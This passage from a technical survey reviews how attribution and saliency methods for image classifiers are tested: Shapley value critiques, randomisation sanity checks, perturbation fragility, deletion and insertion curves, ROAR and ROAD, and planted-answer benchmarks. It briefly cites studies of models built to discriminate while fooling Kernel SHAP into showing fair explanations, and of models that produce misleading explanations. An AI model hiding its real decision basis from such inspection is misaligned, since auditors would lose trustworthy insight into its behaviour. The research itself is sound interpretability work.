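Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, accept much of the criticism from each side and conclude that the choice is a "catch-22". They add that conditional values depend on which columns of a dataset count as features. For example, if the alarm's two detectors are independent and almost always read zero, each has a conditional value of about 1/2 at (2, 1). If the second detector's reading is then recorded twice, in separate columns, knowing any one of the three columns is enough to predict the alarm, so each gets about 1/3. The first detector's score has fallen, although neither the detectors nor the alarm's behaviour has changed.

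Marginal values wouldn't credit a copy that the alarm ignores, but they work poorly when columns depend on each other by definition. If a third column is the product of the first two, replacing its value almost always creates an impossible record. Kumar and colleagues also cite an attack that exploits such records. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real data but not on the records that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations look fair.

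Independent features would remove these problems, but Kumar and colleagues doubt that Shapley values would be informative even then. They object to the linearity axiom, which a game theory textbook describes as "mathematically convenient". Adding two games together has no obvious meaning, and without this axiom other ways to divide the credit become possible. Their example is a product of independent features that each average zero. If any feature is missing, the expected output is zero, so all the features get equal credit, whatever their values. With x1 = 10 and x2 = 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets 1/2. One can defend this result, since both features are equally necessary to the output. But the scores don't reflect the difference between 10 and 0.1, and a user who takes them to measure how strongly each feature pushed the output will misunderstand them.

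*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some functions with true-or-false inputs, an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. The proof gives every combination of the missing features the same weight. This makes the features independent, so switching between marginal and conditional Shapley values would not fix the problem.

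## Tests on altered networks and altered inputs, 2017 to 2026

Software with no access to a network could outline the object in a photograph, so a saliency map that highlights the object is weak evidence about the network, though people tend to trust it. From 2017 on, researchers developed tests that don't depend on how plausible a map looks. Some alter the network and check that the map changes too. Others alter the input in a way that hardly affects the output and check that the map stays the same.

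### Destroying what the network has learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and computed a new saliency map at each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact.

In the label test, a new network trains on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of those labels. This network can only guess the labels of new images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps can't explain how the images relate to their labels.

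They ran the parameter test on Inception v3 in 17 steps. They also used small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST), and ran the label test only on these. Four measures compared the maps:

- Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order.
- The same correlation after dropping the scores' signs.
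- SSIM (structural similarity index), which compares average brightness and local patterns.
- The correlation between the maps' HOGs (histograms of oriented gradients), which record the directions of edges in each part of an image.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed the parameter test because their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. In one example, guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps of a child's X-ray for a network trained to estimate age from bones and for a network with completely random parameters. Shuffling the training labels changed its maps of digits, but most of each digit still had positive scores.

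Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after the weights in several blocks of Inception had been randomized. The correlation between the maps from before and after randomization stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods include the image as a factor, so it remains visible in the maps even if the gradients are random.

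Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no neural network or training data. Its output looked very similar to the maps from guided backpropagation.

Such edges can arise in a very simple network that slides one three-by-three filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The slope for a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs it feeds into are on. In an evenly coloured area they are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same slope. At an edge their states differ, so the slopes differ too. The map therefore shows edges even if the filter is random, and a viewer may mistake them for evidence that the network recognised the object.

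### Guided backpropagation partly copies the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why guided backpropagation gives such clear pictures.

In a small example, a patch of two pixels has values (1, 0) and there are four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond positively, so only their ReLUs can pass a signal back. If both receive a signal of 1 from the layer above, guided backpropagation adds the two filters and gets (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. The plain gradient also passes back negative signals, which guided backpropagation blocks. In a random network, negative signals are as common as positive ones, so the filters tend to cancel and leave noise.

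Nie and colleagues proved that with enough random filters, guided backpropagation in a three-layer convolutional network approximately returns the input image, regardless of the class being explained. Convolutional networks need few filters for this because each filter covers only a small patch of pixels. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters produced a clearer copy of the image than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons. Deconvolution behaves similarly if the network has max pooling.

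In a trained network, the guided backpropagation map copies only part of the image. The filters have learned to respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and patches without those patterns drop out of the map. Which patches drop out depends on training but hardly at all on the class being explained. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the maps looked almost the same whether the final dense layers were trained or random. Across 10,000 images, gradient maps changed much more than guided backpropagation maps when a different class was explained. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

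### How the influence of the top layers disappears

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found similar failures in many methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules, including LRP with the rule that counts only positive terms. On VGG-16, the failing methods gave almost the same map for a randomly chosen class as for the correct one, with an SSIM very close to 1. For the other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8.

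To see why, suppose that every layer has two neurons and that relevance passes down through the matrix

| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To neuron 1 below | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| To neuron 2 below | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Each column shows how one neuron's relevance divides between the two neurons below. The positive-terms rule always produces such a matrix, with no negative entries and columns that add up to 1. Now let the top two neurons stand for "cat" and "dog". An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and an explanation of "dog" with all of it on the second. If every layer has the same matrix, the relevance divides as follows:

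| Layers passed | Explaining "cat" | Explaining "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.800, 0.200) | (0.300, 0.700) |
| 2 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.450, 0.550) |
| 3 | (0.650, 0.350) | (0.525, 0.475) |
| 8 | (0.602, 0.398) | (0.598, 0.402) |

Every layer mixes the two explanations, and because the matrices contain no negative numbers, the explanations end up almost identical. The columns of the combined matrix then all point in the same direction, meaning the matrix has rank one, and the layers above can change only the overall scale of the map. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, long products of matrices without negative entries approach rank one even if the matrices differ.

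Negative entries can prevent this. Eight copies of the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) multiply to 16 times the identity matrix, so "cat" gives (16, 0) and "dog" gives (0, 16). DeepLIFT was the only modified backward rule that passed Sixt and colleagues' tests, because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. LRP's basic rule also avoids the problem, but in ReLU networks it is the same as gradient times input.

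LRP can lose the influence of the top layers even when it allows some negative relevance, as the αβ-rule did with positive terms weighted by 2 and negative terms by 1. Using the basic rule in the dense layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers made VGG-16's maps respond to the top layers, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole areas. This combination didn't solve the problem for ResNet-50. The γ-rule approaches the positive-terms rule as γ grows, so users who raise γ to get a cleaner map may be losing information about the class.

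Guided backpropagation needs a separate explanation because it applies a ReLU to the backward signal, so its backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) presents a theory that covers both guided backpropagation and LRP under weaker assumptions than Nie and colleagues used.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed these failures because photographs in the standard datasets usually show one object, so a map that does not depend on the class still highlights the right object.

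### Objections to the randomisation tests

Some of the apparent failures came from how researchers compared the maps. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to an early version of the parameter test, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). That paper had reported that Integrated Gradients maps barely changed. About 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so with a black baseline they score zero whatever the network's weights. Two maps that share that many zeros and are otherwise random have a correlation of about 0.98 when signs are ignored.

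When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. They got the same correlation between two copies of the image multiplied by different sets of random numbers, so the remaining similarity came from the image. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero. They claimed only that the test had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the tasks used in the sanity checks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may well highlight it too. The two maps can therefore match even if the method is sensitive to the network.

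They designed tasks where the correct map should differ between a trained network and a random one. In one task, they split ImageNet classes into two groups, joined a small photograph from each, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed a test on MNIST images that contained both a digit and a shape.

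Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example images, but it shows that guided backpropagation can reflect training. This is compatible with Nie and colleagues' findings, because a network trained to ignore baboons can learn to filter them out in its earlier layers. The evidence doesn't show that the method can explain two different classes for the same network. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

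Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from conflicting test results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient in the parameter test, but clearly better when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches and measured how far the network's output fell. They found two reasons to distrust the parameter test as a way to rank methods.

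One problem with the weight randomization test is that noisy methods can score well on it. A method that returned new random numbers every time would get an SSIM close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradient maps resemble noise in deep ReLU networks, so some of their apparent sensitivity may have nothing to do with the weights.

The other is that a good map shouldn't change completely when only the top layers are random. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output, whatever the layers above do. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size, and a neuron above sums both groups with random weights. If the strong group's total is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In networks with shortcuts around their layers,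 randomising one layer may hardly change the output, so the map should hardly change either.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map. They also suggest ignoring pixels that the intact layers don't respond to and leaving out whatever passes through the shortcuts. They acknowledge that these refinements are hard to define precisely or must be tailored to a particular architecture.

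### Which of the 2018 verdicts survive

Another reason the original verdict on guided backpropagation was too strong is a bug in the 2018 code, which Sixt and colleagues confirmed. The bug kept the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM from changing when the early layers were randomized. It may partly explain the X-ray example, since all of the second network's layers were random, including the early ones.

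| Method | Verdict in 2018 | After the later work |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Still passes, though noise may improve its result |
| Grad-CAM | Passes | Still passes, but not by every measure |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Mixed | Pass if one keeps the signs |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails completely | Depends on the early layers, but hardly on the top layers or the class |
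| Guided Grad-CAM | Fails completely | Unclear, because of the bug |

Grad-CAM's pass was not clear-cut, because by SSIM its maps for Inception stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. The general warning against judging maps by eye has held up best, since later critics disputed the measures and the tasks but not this warning.

Researchers still use the parameter test, and recent results confirm how much its outcome depends on the measure used to compare maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer for medical images that produces its own attribution map. After complete randomisation, the new map shared only 10.9% of the old map's top tenth of patches, about as many as expected by chance. Yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which would suggest that training hardly mattered. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps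 without negative scores.

The measures also disagree in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested a variant of LRP called SplitLRP. The Spearman correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG correlation about 0.99, but the SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. From SSIM alone, one could conclude that the method depends on those layers, although the pixel ranking barely changed.

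Other recent versions of the test partly address criticisms of it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. LIME and Kernel SHAP give every part of the image the same score for a random ResNet-50, because the network's output no longer depends on which parts are visible. The paper counts such a map as having zero similarity to the original. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random instead of starting at the top, and separately checks that maps change when the image's pixels are shuffled.

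Some researchers also still judge maps by eye. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports that a vision transformer's maps "change visibly" as more of its weights become random, and takes this as a sign that the maps depend on what the model has learned. Given the results for Integrated Gradients, a visible change is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much of the map still comes from the image.

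### Adding a constant that the network cancels

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether maps stay the same when nothing important changes. They added a constant m to every input and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it. A neuron that used to compute w·x + b now receives x + m, so they changed its constant to b − w·m:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b.

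In "The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" (2017), Kindermans et al. added a constant shift to every input and changed the first layer's biases to cancel it. Everything after this step is the same as before, including the prediction and the gradient. They argued that the attribution should also be the same, a requirement they called input invariance. Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case, because the original and modified networks receive different inputs.

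In "The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" (2017), Kindermans et al. trained a network on MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second version for values from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3% accurate. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input and LRP did not. Integrated Gradients gave different maps with a baseline of all zeros and identical ones with a black image as the baseline. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method whose maps it averaged did.

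The alarm with two smoke detectors, min(1, x1 + x2), shows how shifting the inputs can change the scores. Suppose the detectors now give readings that are 1 lower, and the alarm adds 2 to their sum to compensate. The readings (2, 1) become (1, 0), and the alarm still sounds at full volume. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients now gives both detectors a score of zero, because that baseline corresponds to old readings of (1, 1), which already set off the alarm at full volume. With a baseline of (−1, −1), which corresponds to no smoke, the scores are 2/3 and 1/3, as before.

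In Kindermans and colleagues' second network, zero means white instead of black, so the changed score is correct for a comparison with white. Users of Integrated Gradients can avoid the problem by choosing a baseline for what it depicts rather than for its numerical value. This is harder with gradient times input and LRP, because their comparison with zero is built in.

A black baseline doesn't always help. Kindermans and colleagues also added the same checkerboard pattern to every image. This turned the original black image into a checkerboard, so an evenly black baseline no longer matched it, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. Rescaling pixel values is routine, but a shift like this is unlikely to happen by accident.

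Guided backpropagation passed this test even though its maps depend little on the class. A map can be stable because it reflects the network correctly or because it barely reflects it.

### Small changes that the network hardly notices

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, had labelled correctly. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to see. They kept only changes that left the label the same, and the network's confidence didn't change much either.

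Even random changes of this size left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000, whether the method was the gradient, DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients. Changes designed to disrupt the map altered it much more. In a photograph of a truck, they moved the highest scores to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

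The random changes look less serious across the whole map. In a photograph 224 pixels on a side, the top 1,000 pixels are only 2% of the image, so small shifts in the ranking can replace many of them. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact. They also found that maps of the small CIFAR-10 photographs were more stable, which fits their argument that fragility grows with the number of pixels.

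They trace the problem to the many sharp bends in the function that a network computes, whereas the alarm's function has only one. At readings of (0.60, 0.39), the alarm's output is 0.99 and its gradient is (1, 1). At (0.60, 0.41), the output is 1 and the gradient is (0, 0). The Integrated Gradients scores barely change, from (0.60, 0.39) to about (0.59, 0.41), because they average the gradient over the whole path. This may be why the method was harder to disrupt, although in a large network the path crosses many more bends.

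According to Ghorbani and colleagues, the gradient correctly describes the network at both the original and the altered photograph, and the two maps differ because the network behaves differently at each. Even if both maps are correct, a doctor who sees the highlighted region move between two seemingly identical scans can't rely on it to choose where to take a biopsy. The risk is greater when someone wants to mislead the user. Sixt and colleagues cite studies in which researchers deliberately built models that produce misleading explanations.

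## Measuring faithfulness by removal, retraining and planted answers, 2015 to 2026

The tests above can detect a map that hardly depends on the network, but they don't show which of two maps is more faithful, meaning which better reflects what the network computes. Most attempts to measure faithfulness extend the idea behind occlusion. If a map ranks the pixels correctly, destroying the top-ranked ones should change the output more than destroying others.

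### Deletion and insertion curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a score. They divided photographs into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random colours, starting with the most relevant. The score for an image is the average drop in the output f:

1/(L + 1) × the sum over k from 0 to L of [f(original) − f(after k squares)].

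They stopped after 100 squares, about 16% of the picture, and averaged the scores over 5,040 images from each of three datasets. LRP scored best and deconvolution second, and both beat a random order. The gradient did worse than a random order on one dataset, whose photographs differed from those the network had trained on.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two versions that are now most common. The deletion curve plots the class probability as pixels turn black, from the highest score to the lowest, and a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

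An image of five pixels is enough to show how the curves work. Suppose that every pixel has the value 1 and that the network computes

F = 0.6 × max(x1, x2) + 0.3 × x3 + 0.1 × x4.

The model ignores x5, and either x1 or x2 is enough for the first term. The output is 1 for this image and 0 for a black one. Map A ranks the pixels x1, x2, x3, x4, x5. Map B puts x2 fourth, ranking them x1, x3, x4, x2, x5. Insertion starts from a black image here to keep the arithmetic simple.

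| Pixels changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Deletion, map B | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Insertion, map A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Insertion, map B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

Map A scores better on deletion because the first term remains until both ears are removed, while Map B scores better on insertion because the second ear adds nothing once the first is present. Both maps are sensible descriptions of the network, and their scores differ because the two curves measure different things.

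The example also shows that a single ranking can't always identify both the most damaging pixel to remove and the most damaging pair. The most damaging pixel is x3, but the most damaging pair is x1 and x2. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) point out in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that drawing one map per image implicitly assumes such conflicts don't occur, and they concede that this assumption is unrealistic for many models.

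Real photographs show a similar split. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), insertion favours maps that spread credit out, and deletion favours sharp ones. That would explain why RISE, whose maps are smooth, scores so well on insertion.

### Grading a method by its own procedure

RISE computes its scores by multiplying parts of the image by zero, and the deletion test then sets pixels to zero. Petsiuk and colleagues reported these results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

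| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |

The resemblance makes RISE's lead weaker evidence than it looks. It doesn't guarantee a better score, though, since not all three methods that remove parts of the image beat Grad-CAM.

With some measures the circularity is complete. Infidelity, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it, is the average of

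(φ·I − [F(x) − F(x − I)])²

over a chosen set of perturbations I, where φ is the attribution. It compares the change that the scores predict with the change that actually occurs, so lower is better. Suppose each perturbation blacks out one pixel. The actual changes are then exactly the occlusion scores, (0, 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0) in the five-pixel example, and occlusion gets a perfect infidelity of 0. The Shapley values are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0) and get 0.036. This test therefore prefers the map that gives both ears nothing.

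Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, even for a linear model, the attribution method that scores best on deletion can depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Blacking out a pixel changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank pixels by this product, so they are optimal on deletion with a zero baseline. Adding random noise to a pixel instead makes the change depend on the pixel's weight but not its value, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal.

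They also compared more than 15 methods on ResNet-50 with 11 different replacements. The deletion ranking varied greatly with the replacement. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images early in the process, so a method could score well by getting past those images quickly. Filling the gaps with a generative model doesn't solve the problem, because the model can restore the removed evidence, such as the snow behind a husky.

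Their remedy is a reference image built for each network so that the activations entering its last layer are zero. This image removed more information than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training data. However, it depends on the network being tested, and the search for it may not find the best one.

Møller and colleagues took the circularity further by training a second network to produce maps that do well on the insertion and deletion curves. For each training image, their method, Ra-NEM, picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels, and adjusts the second network to raise the class's probability. Averaged over four image classifiers, it scored 0.494 on insertion minus deletion, against 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients.

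Training on the curves is reasonable if one accepts them as the definition of faithfulness, but the high score is then no longer independent evidence. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) connect this problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Ra-NEM also came only fifth on VGG-16, well behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because Ra-NEM predicts each map without checking it against the network's output for that image.

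Comparing a method's scores with random ones helps to detect an uninformative method, but the result depends on the setup. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), occlusion scored below a random map on insertion for three of four networks, although it had scored close to the other methods in Petsiuk and colleagues' test.

### Remove and retrain

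The output may fall because the removed pixels mattered or because the damaged image is off-distribution. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has three steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
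3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should make accuracy fall quickly, because those pixels carry the information. The new networks have trained on images with grey pixels, so such images are no longer outside their training distribution.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (birds), training five ResNet-50 networks for each altered dataset. When a random 90% of the pixels were removed, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike its training data, not from lost information.

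The gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets and at every fraction removed. They also did no better than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Plain SmoothGrad did worse than the random ranking too, but two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean.

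Some of the failure may come from the sign of the scores. Ranking pixels by signed scores puts a pixel that strongly lowers the output last, although it carries information. Squaring the three basic methods' scores, without averaging, made the methods perform slightly better than random. The much larger gains of the two variants remained unexplained.

An experiment by Hooker and colleagues on a small dataset supports the case for retraining. Only four of the dataset's 16 features were informative, and the experiment used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed flat until the uninformative 75% of the features had been removed.

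But retraining produces a different network, which may rely on different pixels. In the five-pixel example, suppose that x5 also predicts the label, though the original network ignores it. The retrained network can learn to use x5, so removing the pixels the original relied on may barely lower accuracy, even if the map identified them correctly. ROAR therefore tests which pixels carry information about the label more than which ones a particular network uses. When several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

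### The shape of the hole

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, a cue the original network never had. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted this extra cue, and Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed how strong it is in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

They give the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR greys it out. The new network can then use the position of the grey area to classify the image, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a low score.

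To describe the leak in general, they use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

ROAR measures the left side. The term of interest is the first on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask itself. The third term can cancel the second, but it becomes zero if the mask is visible in the altered image, for example when every removed pixel has the same grey value.

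Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the black-and-white masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. The masks came from Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and their averaged variants, mostly the same methods Hooker and colleagues had tested. Random masks contain no information about the class, so this leak may help explain why so many methods had performed worse than a random ranking.

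The remedy is to make the removal hard to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some of those neighbours are also missing, the equations for the missing pixels have to be solved together. Adding a little random noise then hides the fact that each replaced pixel is an exact average.

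They tested the effect by ranking eight methods twice, removing the most relevant pixels first for one ranking and the least relevant first for the other. A fair test should give similar rankings. They also checked whether retraining still affected the result.

| Rank correlation between | Grey pixels | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
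| Most and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the corrected rankings. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

The correction also changed the ranking of four versions of Integrated Gradients in the test that greyed out the most relevant pixels first. The version averaged with plain SmoothGrad moved from last place to first, while the squared version, one of the best performers in ROAR, came third. These results are for small CIFAR-10 images, though experiments on Food-101 supported the general findings.

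ROAD doesn't remove every bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the network or the data. This processing can't add information about the network's decision, but it often improved the ROAR score. They attribute the improvement to a bias toward blurry masks, which they also found in ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported the same effect on a smaller scale, when smoothing its own maps raised their scores to the level of Grad-CAM's. One likely reason for the bias is that a network can predict a single missing pixel from its neighbours but not a whole missing patch.

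Researchers still use ROAD as a safeguard against masks leaking information. Kim and colleagues added it to their 2026 tests of spectral paths for Integrated Gradients, and the spectral path again came first on all three ImageNet classifiers. Leakage is therefore less likely to explain their earlier result, but blur could still play a part because their path adds coarse shapes before fine detail.

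### Planting the answer

Another approach is to build the data so that the right answer is known in advance. Four studies from 2019 to 2022 did this in different ways.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects into photographs of scenes. They trained two networks on the same pictures, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. A correct attribution map should give the object's pixels more credit in the first network than in the second. Some methods were prone to false positives, giving high scores to pixels that mattered little to the prediction. The design can only test whether credit differs between the networks in the right direction, because nobody knows how much the scene network still relies on the object.

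Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image stacks two blocks in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit and the other a pattern that is the same for every class, so a correct map should highlight only the digit. The gradients of networks with standard training highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks, which had learned from images altered to cause misclassification, concentrated on the digit.

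The gradients seem to highlight the empty block because digits appear there in other images. When the digit was always in the same place, the standard networks' gradients no longer highlighted the other block. The gradient is a correct slope in both cases, and a network that has learned to look for digits in two places may well be sensitive to both. But the map doesn't reliably show the evidence in a particular image, which is how people commonly read it. The contrast with adversarially trained networks also means that a result for a standard network may not carry over to them.

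In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) reassigned the labels in a dataset so that the original content no longer helped predict them, then added a cue, such as a watermark, that matched the new labels. A network can be accurate on such data only by using the cue, so a correct attribution should credit it. They tested saliency maps, attention weights and models that select a few words as the basis for their predictions, and found enough deficiencies to recommend that new methods pass such a test before use. This design gives the strongest guarantee of what the network uses, but the guarantee holds only for networks trained on the altered data.

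In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults instead:

- They matched backgrounds to classes, so a correct map should highlight the background. The methods they tested did reveal this fault.
- They gave some training images wrong labels, which a useful map should help to identify. The maps didn't do so conclusively.
- They reset some of the network's layers, as in the parameter test, and again found guided backpropagation and similar methods insensitive to the higher layers.
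- They gave the network inputs unlike its training data, to see whether the maps would give this away.

They also asked people to find the faulty networks, which is a separate question from whether the maps are correct.

A mislabelled image is a harder case than a false background because no part of the picture is wrong, so even a perfectly faithful map might look ordinary. Planted cues also tend to be strong and compact, so a method that finds a watermark may still miss evidence spread over a whole photograph.

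Using human annotations as the planted answer is riskier because it can penalise a faithful map, as in the pointing game. Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that a map can score well by always highlighting the centre, where photographers tend to put the subject.

### How far do the measures agree?

Dembinsky and colleagues read 866 papers in full for their January 2026 review and found 362 that proposed a way to evaluate explanations automatically, or a variant of one. They sorted these measures into 41 groups, which cover other kinds of explanation as well as attributions. Eighteen groups are meant to measure faithfulness directly, called fidelity in the review, and three more do so in part. Datasets with known answers account for 119 of the references, removal guided by the explanation for 75, and retraining for only 10.

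The review doesn't test whether the measures agree, and leaves that to future work. It also reports that few of the measures have a threshold for what counts as a good explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of unit tests for attribution methods, similarly argues that without a known answer, most measures give only a rough idea of how methods compare.

The available evidence suggests that agreement between tests is weak. Rong and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues that found "alarmingly low agreement" among tests without retraining. Rong and colleagues' own correction raised the correlation to about 0.6, but only between two versions of the same test. In 2024, Blücher and colleagues proposed a more consistent score that worked on six methods, but Picard and colleagues found that it was not entirely stable with more methods and replacements. Møller and colleagues ranked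 three methods in the same order on one network whether the replacement was noise, black or blur, but the large gaps between the methods made this an easy case.

Better measurement can't remove all of the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity and two other common criteria can each rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. The other two criteria look only at the top-ranked features. Sufficiency is the drop in the output when one keeps nothing else, so it should be small. Comprehensiveness is the drop when one removes them, so it should be large. For the top two pixels in the five-pixel example:

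| | Keeps or removes | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | x1 and x2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Map B | x1 and x3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

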